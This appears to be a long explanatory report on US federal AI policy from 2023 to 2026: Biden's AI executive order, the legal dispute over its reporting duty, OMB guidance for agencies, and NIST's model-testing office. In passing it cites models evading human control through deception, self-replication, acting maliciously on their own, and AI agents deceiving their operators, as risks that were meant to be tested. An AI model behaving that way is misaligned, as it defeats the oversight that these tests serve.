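# Gopal Ratnam's coverage of federal agency AI policy and executive orders

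## Ratnam's work and the 2023 order on AI

Gopal Ratnam is a journalist in Washington, D.C., who writes about technology policy and national security. He covered technology legislation for Congressional Quarterly and Roll Call, two linked publications that report on Congress. The main federal policy on artificial intelligence during Joe Biden's presidency was an executive order that Biden signed on October 30, 2023. In it, Biden told federal agencies to write safety guidance for AI, manage the risks of their own AI systems and collect information from the companies building the most powerful models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, keeping a campaign promise, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*.

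Ratnam came to technology from defense reporting. Steve Komarow, vice president and news director of CQ Roll Call, announced the hire in a memo published by Adweek. He wrote that Ratnam had been a reporter at Defense News, a national security reporter at Bloomberg News and a senior writer at Foreign Policy magazine, then a contributing writer at the Council on Foreign Relations. Ratnam's new job was to cover homeland security and write the defense newsletter. By 2020 Ratnam was also writing about technology. Ratnam's contributor page at the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, lists two articles from that year, one on Covid-19 tracing apps and one on the lack of an American privacy law. An undated biography from the foundation describes Ratnam as a senior staff writer for Congressional Quarterly and Roll Call, covering policy and legislation on modern technologies.

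Ratnam has since become an independent journalist, according to another contributor page, Tech Policy Press' *Gopal Ratnam*. None of these biographies gives the date Ratnam left Roll Call. Ratnam may or may not still have been on staff when Roll Call published *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) in October and *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) the following June, so neither article is evidence of what Ratnam reported.

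Two earlier Roll Call stories deal directly with Biden's AI order and its consequences: *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, from the day of the signing, and *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift*, from October 29, 2024. Both fit Ratnam's beat, but Ratnam's authorship is unconfirmed because copies of the stories carry no reporter's name. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose vice president Daniel Castro gave an interview for the 2024 story, credited it only to "CQ Roll Call" in *Biden's AI National Security Memo Calls for Heavy Lift* (2024). Ratnam does have a confirmed credit for the 2020 articles for the German foundation, but they predate the order by three years.

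### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. On the day of the signing, Fortune (2023) described it as a directive that "can be enforced as law," which is roughly right for agencies but misleading for everyone else. A president can tell a department what to study, write, buy or demand, as long as the Constitution or an act of Congress already provides the power. A president cannot use an order to create new powers or spend money that Congress has not approved. A president also cannot order Congress to legislate, although MeriTalk wrote that Biden had "directed Congress" to pass a data privacy law. The next president can revoke the order.

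The text of Biden's AI order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), shows these limits. Biden left independent regulatory agencies out of the definition of "agency" and only "encouraged" them to take part. The Energy Department had to carry out its plan for AI testing tools only as far as the law and its budget allowed. Biden needed a statute to reach private companies, and he chose the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over companies for national defense. Whether the act covered AI developers was soon disputed.

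Two offices did much of the work. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees how agencies spend money and run themselves, and Biden asked it for instructions on how they should use AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance. It cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market, and its guidance is not binding unless another authority makes it so.

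The 2023 order directed over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 specific actions in eight policy areas, from safety and privacy to workers and civil rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). Section 4, on safety and security, contained 27 of the requirements that had a deliverable and a due date. The law firm Akin Gump, in *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*, described the order as aimed primarily at federal agencies, with a number of requirements for private companies. Roll Call's headline and opening focused on the requirements for companies. That was a reasonable news judgment because the duty on private firms was new, but it gives a lopsided picture of an order that was mostly a work plan for the government.

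### Which models the order covered

Roll Call reported that companies training AI "through so-called foundational models" had to reveal safety results to U.S. agencies. Foundation models, as they are usually called, are AI models trained on large amounts of data and adaptable to many uses. By 2023 that definition covered many systems, including small ones that nobody thought dangerous.

Biden's category was narrower. Section 4.2 applied to "dual-use foundation models," and the definition in section 3 had several parts, all of which a model had to meet. It had to learn from broad data, generally without human-written labels. It needed at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it had to be useful across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or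 be easy to modify so that it did. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control through deception

Roll Call also wrote that the models might pose risks "depending on how they're deployed." The order, however, classified models by what they could do. A developer who put filters on a dangerous model before offering it to the public still had a dual-use foundation model, because the definition explicitly disregarded such safeguards.

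A definition like this is hard to apply before anyone has measured the model, so Biden added a numerical rule. The Commerce Secretary was to define the technical conditions for reporting and, until then, enforce a threshold based on computing power. The threshold applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines sat in one data center, had very fast links between them and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are slower, so the cluster rule covered facilities able to train a covered model in a matter of weeks.

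The most important omission from Roll Call's story is the order's computing threshold. The Congressional Research Service cited researchers' estimates that the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations was "more than any model trained to date," with OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it. The threshold therefore probably covered no finished model on the day of the signing, but a reader of the story would have assumed that the makers of ChatGPT now had to hand over its test results.

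The reporting duty also covered planned training. It applied to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model, so a developer preparing a larger training run could have to report to the government before the model existed. The drafting is a little awkward, because the interim threshold refers to a model that "was trained" with a given amount of computing. That phrase excludes planned training if read strictly, but includes it when read with the rest of the section.

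### Tests, or reports of tests

The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require ongoing reports from companies on three subjects. The first was their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which are in effect the model itself) and how the company guarded them. The third was the results of red-team testing (a structured attempt to find flaws in a system, often by attacking it) and what the company had done to fix any flaws.

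Roll Call mentioned only the test results, so besides overstating how many companies were covered, the story understated what they had to report. It left out the information about weights and security, which may have been as valuable as the test scores to a government worried about theft by a foreign state.

Roll Call's story went further than the order on testing. It reported that NIST would set the standard for tests "that companies must undertake before AI systems are released." Neither section 4.1, which contains NIST's assignment, nor section 4.2 requires companies to run tests or makes testing a condition of release. Section 4.1 directed NIST to help developers who wanted to test. NIST had 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to conduct red-team tests. It also had to extend its existing frameworks for AI risk and secure software to cover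 generative AI, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and help make testing facilities available.

Once NIST's guidelines existed, companies had to report a model's performance in "relevant" red-team testing based on them, which arguably implied a duty to do the testing. Before then, companies had to report the results of any testing they had conducted on four risks: easier access to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This wording more clearly left testing optional, since a company that had tested for none of these risks had no results to report. Section 4.2 also included no provision for responding to alarming results, so the government would have needed some other power to act on them.

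Officials also spoke as if the reporting requirement set a safety standard. When it was about to take effect, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar," as Carrier Management (2024) reported. Section 4.2 sets no such standard, but a reporter on a same-day deadline, working from a long legal text and from officials who talked this way, could easily conclude that it does.

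### The other agencies' tasks

Roll Call covered each of the remaining safety tasks in a sentence or two. The table compares Roll Call's summary with the order and includes due dates from the Congressional Research Service.

| Subject | As Roll Call reported it | In the order |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to energy, water and other critical facilities | The Energy and Homeland Security departments assess them | Agencies responsible for each sector assess the risks and report to Homeland Security by January 28, 2024, then every year |
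| Energy Department testing | Not mentioned | Energy plans and develops tools to check whether AI models can produce nuclear, chemical, biological and similar threats, by July 26, 2024 |
| Standards for critical infrastructure | Homeland Security applies NIST's testing standards | Homeland Security works NIST's existing AI risk framework into safety guidelines for operators, by April 27, 2024 |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Homeland Security establishes it | Homeland Security establishes it as an advisory committee, with no due date |
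| Federally funded life science | Companies develop standards against AI-engineered biological dangers | Funding agencies make recipients buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework, by October 24, 2024 |

Most of these differences are normal in a summary, but the life-science row shows an error about who had to do what. The White House science office was to write the screening framework, and suppliers were to follow it. Laboratories with federal grants only had to choose suppliers that followed the framework, not develop a standard themselves.

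The story arguably understated the order's provisions on infrastructure. Within 240 days of the Homeland Security guidelines, the national security adviser and the OMB director were to coordinate steps toward making them mandatory, in whole or in part. This directive came closer to compulsory safety rules than anything Biden asked of NIST.

### The pledges and the licensing plan

Roll Call reported that the order "codifies" voluntary commitments that seven companies made in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It left out eight more companies that had joined by September 12. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which reported the additions, called the pledges a "bridge to government action."

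"Codifies" overstates what Biden's AI order did with the July pledges. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*, summarized those pledges as including security testing before release and sharing information about risks with governments and others. The order made part of the sharing mandatory but left testing before release voluntary. The pledges applied only to the companies that made them, while section 4.2 of the order applied to any company above the threshold.

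In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a stronger measure than the order: a new federal agency for AI. Developers of generative models like ChatGPT would have had to register with the agency, which could have issued licenses and gathered data on harmful incidents. It could also have refused licenses, a power missing from section 4.2 of the order. Legislative aides told Roll Call that a bill on AI safety could emerge by the end of 2023.

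Congress did not pass such a law. As of June 2025, it had enacted no law giving an agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That September, Hawley and Blumenthal were preparing a bill for a federal program to evaluate the risks of AI systems, PYMNTS reported in *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025). While Biden's AI order was in force, developers' duty to report rested only on the Defense Production Act.

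## Could the president compel companies, and could agencies keep up?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that a president could get industry to make what the military needed. Section 4.2 of Biden's order said the companies' reports were meant to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense, but Biden did not claim that the country was short of AI. The main legal dispute over the order was whether the act covered reports for that purpose.

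### The case for the reporting duty

The administration's best argument is that the act gives the president power to collect information as well as powers over production. Section 705 lets him require reports from any person when he needs them to administer the act, and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department has used that section for decades to send compulsory surveys to defense suppliers.

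On this reading, section 4.2 was another survey. Biden required companies to report to the government but did not restrict what they could build or sell. The military was likely to depend on AI models from a handful of private companies, so the government had a defense reason to ask who was training them, whether a foreign state could steal the weights and whether the models were safe to rely on.

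Biden's defenders in Congress mostly pointed to Congress's own inaction. At a subcommittee hearing on March 21, 2024, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly of Virginia, said that Congress had some 28 AI bills before it and had enacted none. He argued that this left a vacuum the president was obliged to fill. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, also said that Biden had turned to the Defense Production Act because Congress had not legislated, and added that the act supported only a few provisions of a long order.

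Connolly's point explains why Biden acted but does little to show that he had the power to do so. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, replied that slowness in Congress does not give a president the right to legislate, and he was right on the law. The reporting duty needed a legal basis in the 1950 act, however little Congress had done since.

### The case against it

The attorneys general of 20 states had already objected in a February 2024 letter to the Commerce Secretary, writing that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything." Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, summarized the critics' view that the act lets the government promote and prioritize production but not act as a gatekeeper for new technology.

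Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, gave the most careful version of the argument:

1. The act addresses threats to industry's ability to supply what national defense needs. No such threat existed, because the United States led the world in AI. If anything, the White House seemed worried about too much AI.
2. Even if there had been a shortage, section 4.2 would not have relieved it. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson answered that it was documents full of sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information.
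3. The act cannot be a shortcut around Congress, which was considering its own AI bills at the time.

The second point is strong against the act's production powers but much weaker against its information power, since a survey produces only documents. Burchett also asked whether a president had used the act before to extract information from companies. Neither Chilson nor Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, knew of an earlier case, though the Commerce Department's supplier surveys are examples.

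The critics can still make a narrower argument, though. Those surveys are meant to find shortages and fragile suppliers, while a standing demand for test results on biological weapons and self-replication looks more like safety regulation than a study of industrial capacity. The demand for information about training plans and computing clusters was probably easier to defend.

Mace and Chilson also raised a problem that the administration's defenders never really answered. Mace said the act exists for wars and emergencies, but AI is not going away, so the new power had no natural end. Chilson said the order offered "no limiting principle." If a president can demand a company's test results because the military may come to rely on its product, he can probably do the same in any important new field. Turner Lee replied that Congress should set the limits.

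Mace also doubted that the government could protect what it collected. Hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before, and Mace cited a Brookings scholar's warning that the reports would amount to a target list for foreign spies.

Some other complaints did not match the order's terms. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to government-run testing, but section 4.2 asked for the results of companies' own tests. Mace spoke of companies handing over secrets daily. Chilson warned that the order's definition of AI was broad enough to cover ordinary business software. That was a fair criticism of other sections, but section 4.2 applied to the much narrower category of dual-use foundation models.

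No court appears to have decided whether the president could compel companies to report this information. Chilson had heard that the Commerce Department asked some companies for information in mid-December 2023, although no existing model was thought to meet the computing threshold. Timmons asked who would go to jail if a company refused, and none of the witnesses could tell him. By October 2024, according to the White House, companies had reported test results, training plans and large computing clusters, and the Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Most of the companies best placed to sue had promised in 2023 to share such information anyway, which may be why the question was never properly tested. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left little to sue over.

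### What OMB told agencies to do

Biden was on firmer ground when he gave orders to his own agencies. Chilson told the subcommittee that the parts of the order on the government's own use of AI were the likeliest to be productive, and Mace praised the provisions on the federal AI workforce. Congress had also asked for some of this. Two statutes, from 2020 and 2022, had already told OMB to write guidance on agencies' use of AI, as Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, point out. (Friedler worked on the Biden guidance as a White House official.)

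OMB issued the guidance on March 28, 2024, exactly 150 days after Biden signed the order. Vice President Kamala Harris presented it to reporters as three binding requirements, on safeguards, transparency and oversight, in the White House's *Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The text, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set this timetable:

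- By May 27, 2024, each agency had to name a chief AI officer. An existing official could take the job if he or she had significant expertise in AI. The 24 agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include all the big departments, also had to convene a board of senior officials to govern their use of AI.
- By September 24, 2024, each agency had to publish a plan for complying with the guidance, or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to.
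- Every year, each agency had to publish a list of its uses of AI. From 2024 the list had to identify the uses that affected people's rights or safety and explain how the agency was managing the risks. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list individual uses.
- By December 1, 2024, agencies had to apply a set of minimum safeguards to uses affecting rights or safety, or stop using the AI.

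The guidance covered independent regulatory agencies, which Biden's AI order had only encouraged to take part. It did not cover AI in national security systems.

It also gave agencies three ways around the December deadline. OMB could extend the deadline for a particular use by up to a year if the agency asked before October 15. A chief AI officer could waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. The officer could also decide, after a documented risk assessment, that a use OMB presumed to affect rights or safety did not in fact do so. Agencies had to report the officer's waivers and decisions to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of them where the law allowed.

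### A diagnostic tool in a veterans' hospital

Harris gave the example of AI that helps doctors in veterans' hospitals diagnose patients. If the Department of Veterans Affairs had wanted to buy software that flags possible tumors in lung scans, it would have had to apply both the safety and the rights safeguards, because OMB presumed that AI "providing medical diagnoses" affected both.

Before using the software, the department would write an impact assessment, which would have to state the tool's purpose and how to measure its benefit, perhaps in shorter waits for a diagnosis. The department would also examine where the training data came from and whether the patients in it resembled the veterans it treats. Next it would test the software in conditions close to those in a working hospital. If the vendor refused to share its code, the department could feed in scans and check the answers.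 Someone who had not worked on the system would then review the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the department was not supposed to use the software.

Because the tool affected rights, the department would also compare its accuracy across demographic groups and consult veterans about it. Harris said the department would first have to "demonstrate that AI does not produce racially biased diagnoses." The written rule was slightly less strict. Agencies had to look for significant disparities, reduce those that caused unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using the AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

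Once the software was running, the department would monitor it, retest it at least once a year and train doctors not to defer to it too readily. It would tell patients that AI was involved and, where practicable, let them choose a human alternative. If the tool's output harmed a veteran, for instance by contributing to a refusal of treatment, the department would have to notify the veteran and, where practicable, provide a human review.

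Whether the safeguards applied depended heavily on how doctors used the tool. OMB's definitions covered AI whose output was a "principal basis" for a decision. If radiologists read every scan themselves before looking at the software's answer, the department's chief AI officer might have concluded that the safeguards did not apply. But simple tools were not exempt. Friedler and Selbst note that the guidance also covered basic statistical models, such as one the department already used to score the health risks of veterans in its care.

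### Deadlines and clearances in the national security memo

Biden covered national security systems in a separate memo on October 24, 2024. It told the Pentagon, the spy agencies and several other departments to adopt AI while protecting civil rights and privacy. Roll Call reported that some of the deadlines were only 30 days away. The National Security Agency had until February to develop a way to run rapid classified tests of whether AI models could worsen cyberattacks. The State Department and two other bodies had four months to write a strategy on international norms, and the AI Safety Institute had until April to test new models.

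Josh Wallin, a fellow in the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, told Roll Call that the memo was "a heavy lift" and compared the work to assembling a plane in flight. Agencies would have to hire experts quickly, get them security clearances and start on the tasks while private companies were putting money and talent into their own models. He said many of the agencies had perhaps not paid much attention to AI before, but he also called the work critical.

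Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who had recently left a senior Pentagon post covering military AI, told Roll Call that the tasks and deadlines came out of months of discussion among the agencies. That makes it more likely that the schedule was realistic, but the agencies still needed staff with security clearances. The memo also directed the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments to use their legal powers to bring in foreign talent, but this would be a slow way to staff classified work because security clearances normally go only to U.S. citizens.

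Civilian agencies were already hiring AI experts slowly. The target was 500 by 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). Government Executive (2024) reported that agencies had hired more than 200 technologists by late July 2024, and OPM (2024), the government's personnel office, put the total for the year at over 250 AI practitioners. That was about half the target, even though OPM had let agencies use a faster hiring process for AI specialists since December 2023.

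The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024) counted thousands of applicants by April, so a shortage was not the main problem. Government Executive quoted a source who said that good candidates did not understand the job descriptions or gave up during a long hiring process. In remarks republished by Stanford Law School, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho praised the faster process but warned of a "talent blip" because OPM had still not produced the forecast of AI jobs or the formal job category that Congress had required in 2020.

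These hiring figures support Wallin's judgment, although they mostly concern less secretive work. No article by Ratnam on the OMB guidance or AI hiring has been found.

### Did agencies finish on schedule?

On October 30, 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed "on schedule" every action that Biden's AI order had set for its first year, more than 100 in all. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked 13 of the order's requirements on management and hiring and found all 13 fully implemented as of June 2024, which gives the claim some outside support. But most of those 13 were jobs for a few central offices, such as setting up a council or issuing instructions, so the finding is little evidence of what happened when instructions reached hundreds of agencies.

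Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) studied that wider group in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. Most of the team, which included Ho, were at Stanford. They narrowed an official list of federal agencies and their parts to the 266 that the OMB guidance covered. They then searched each one's website, the government's central AI site and public search engines for a named chief AI officer and a compliance plan. They also scored the plans on 18 points, read budget requests for 2025 and interviewed some of the officers anonymously. Their figures stop at October 20, 2024.

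| Duty under the OMB guidance | 24 main agencies | 11 other large agencies | All 266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer publicly named | 24 | 9 | 80 |
| Plan, or statement of no AI use, published by the September 24 deadline | 19 | 3 | Not given |
| Plan or statement published by October 20 | 24 | 6 | 55 |

The last column makes agencies' compliance look worse than it was. The guidance required agencies to give the officer's name to OMB, not to the public, so some of the missing 186 probably had an officer. Many smaller bodies also relied on a plan from their parent department. Counting these bodies together with their parent departments, Wang and colleagues found that about 64 percent had published something.

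The deadline for plans is a fairer test, because publication was compulsory. Of the 35 largest agencies, 22 met it and another eight published within weeks. Compliance was still much better than under an AI order from Trump's first term, under which only 5 of 40 agencies had published the required plans.

The White House's claim may still be accurate, because the White House counted tasks in Biden's AI order, while OMB's guidance required the late plans. A reader of the announcement could easily have missed that distinction and wrongly concluded that agencies had met all their deadlines.

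The study also found that 71 of the 80 named officers already had another job, often as chief information officer, and that only the Justice Department had hired from outside government. Some officers defended the arrangement in interviews, saying that an insider knows the agency's systems and that a small agency may not need a full-time post, though officers at larger agencies were more likely to see the value of one. Outside the Defense Department, the average request to support a chief AI officer's work was $270,000, roughly the cost of one or two senior employees. The Commerce Department, which had some of the order's largest tasks, called AI governance "broadly unfunded" in its plan.

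Wang and colleagues warned of "compliance theater," in which agencies satisfy the rules on paper but neglect their purpose. Their evidence is consistent with that worry but doesn't prove it, because they measured whether agencies had filed documents and could not assess whether the safeguards worked. Their data also end six weeks before the December 1 deadline, so they cannot show whether any part of the government, including a veterans' hospital, had tested its AI or switched it off by then.

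## Should NIST test advanced AI models?

The OMB guidance dealt with AI that agencies used themselves. In the national security memo, Biden also assigned the AI Safety Institute, a small office at NIST, to test models that private companies had built but not yet released. Roll Call reported that the institute had until April 2025 to "pursue voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier AI models," meaning the most capable models of the day. The testers were to check whether a model could help someone launch cyberattacks or develop biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models.

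### "Subject to private sector cooperation"

Roll Call noted that the memo's deadline was "subject to private sector cooperation." The institute could not force a company to hand over a model, so it needed each company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI had already consented in agreements signed in August 2024. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited those agreements the following January when it asked for more money for NIST.

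John Miller, senior vice president of policy at ITI, told Roll Call that companies could complete the tests, or at least begin them, by the 180-day deadline, partly because such work was under way. ITI is a trade group whose members include Google, IBM, Intel and Meta. Miller objected to the order of the work, because the institute had the same 180 days to issue guidance on how to test models, and the first tests might be over before the guidance existed. He said it was reasonable to ask how the two timelines would "sync up."

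It was fair to question testing models before the guidance was finished, but doing so was not a serious problem. Early tests help show what the guidance should say, although their results are harder to compare without a common method. The institute and its British counterpart published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, while the institute's guidelines on the misuse of powerful models were still a draft in January 2025. The institute had tested two models months before the memo's deadline, but the memo did not prompt the Sonnet test, since Anthropic released that model two days before Biden signed it.

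### The case for a permanent, better-funded institute

NIST researchers had studied speech recognition since the 1990s and bias in facial recognition for decades, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). The leaders of the Senate AI Caucus, Republican Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, supported NIST's role. Rounds said NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services to the whole government. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent.

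Companies may have had several reasons to ask for a government tester. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that NIST does groundwork, such as developing ways to measure models, that no single firm has a reason to do. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* added that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away. Companies probably also preferred a voluntary tester to the licensing agency that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

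The institute never had much money. Congress provided the first $10 million in a March 2024 spending bill, according to *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), from Senator Young's office. The next month, more than 80 companies, universities and other groups asked Congress to prioritize NIST's budget request, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that the institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco by January 2025.

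The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* compared the US institute's funding with that of similar bodies in Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore and found that the United States had announced the least. The gap was still wide in November 2026, when the office's allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The complaint about underfunding is persuasive because by then the office had more companies to work with and the same money as in its first year.

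### Kratsios and the case for measurement

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Trump, said in July 2025 that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety. He objected especially to "x-risk evals," which test for dangers that might threaten humanity's existence. FedScoop's *Kratsios* reported that he wanted NIST to go "back to basics" by working out how to measure AI models and publishing standards, after which industry could run whatever evaluations it wanted.

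A test of "uplift," the extra ability that a model gives someone trying to do harm, illustrates the difference. Researchers can set two groups the same task, let only one use the model, and compare the results. In Kratsios's view, NIST should set the method, including the tasks and scoring, and leave companies to run the trial on each new model. Some of NIST's recent work fits that view, including a draft on measuring uplift that is open for comment until February 22, 2027. On the same page as the draft, NIST describes a new program that gives researchers a closed environment for testing AI. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that the program would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

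Kratsios has a good practical argument, since an office of 30 people cannot test every important model but many testers can use a sound method. But a good method is hard to write without trying it on the newest models, and a company testing its own product has an interest in a reassuring result. The government also has some of the necessary knowledge. An aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee told Roll Call in October 2026 that tests on biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside firms might be well placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Dividing the work by expertise seems more sensible than keeping NIST out of testing.

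The administration has not followed Kratsios's advice consistently either. The day before he spoke, the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that the renamed institute build evaluations for national security. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

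### Why the institute outlived Biden's order

A week before the 2024 election, Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation told Roll Call that a Trump administration would probably "just pull the plug" on Biden's memo and take its own approach to AI. Trump did revoke Biden's AI order, but the institute survived because, according to the Conference Board, a business research group, it had "a separate legal foundation" from the order.

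Biden's executive order gave NIST a list of tasks, but the Commerce Department created the institute by an administrative decision. Some accounts at the time blurred this distinction. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* said Biden created the institute by executive order, and NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* credited "the direction of President Biden." The department probably relied on its general authority over NIST, which did not depend on the order. The weakness of this arrangement is that a later Commerce Secretary can redirect or close the office without asking Congress.

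Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used that freedom in June 2025, when he renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. It stayed within NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025).

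Much of the work continued. The taskforce on AI's national security risks that the institute formed in November 2024 included people from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the center kept working with companies on a voluntary basis, although it renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions.

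The priorities did change, though. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the current tasks, which emphasize "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list omits models that act maliciously on their own, which Biden's memo included. The center must also assess foreign models for back doors and help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. That last task is in tension with testing, because the same office now examines companies' products and defends their interests overseas.

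The longer name on that page dates from the autumn of 2026. In September, Trump told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*), and CAISI became CAISSI.

### What NIST has published

The clearest change since 2025 is in whose models the office reports on publicly. These are its main published tests of named models.

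| Published | Model tested | Developer | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, United States | Before release |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, United States | Before release |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | After release |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | After release |
| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | After release |
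| After mid-August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | After release |

The center may well have tested American models under its new agreements and given the results only to the companies. But it cannot block a release, so it can influence one only by persuading the developer in private or by informing everyone else. If it never publishes its results, outsiders cannot tell whether private persuasion works.

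In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about press reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its test findings. Earlier that month, Trump had ordered the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he supported a role for the National Security Agency but asked that the center continue its work alongside that agency and publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and he praised the center's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

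The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research." That is too broad, because NIST lists the assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both released after the reported instruction, and a newer document on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The claim is more plausible if limited to tests of American models.

The center has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026, a new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary.

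More recently, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think reporting there could bring the center more prominence and money. Neither had clearly happened by then, but the center is badly placed to resist pressure because it has no permanent director and isn't backed by a law.

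### The bills to make it permanent

Congress has been trying to write the office into law since 2024. That July, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to authorize the institute, as it announced in *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, but a few Republican senators objected, including Ted Cruz of Texas, who now chairs the committee. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsors tried again in February 2026, with CAISI in place of the institute.

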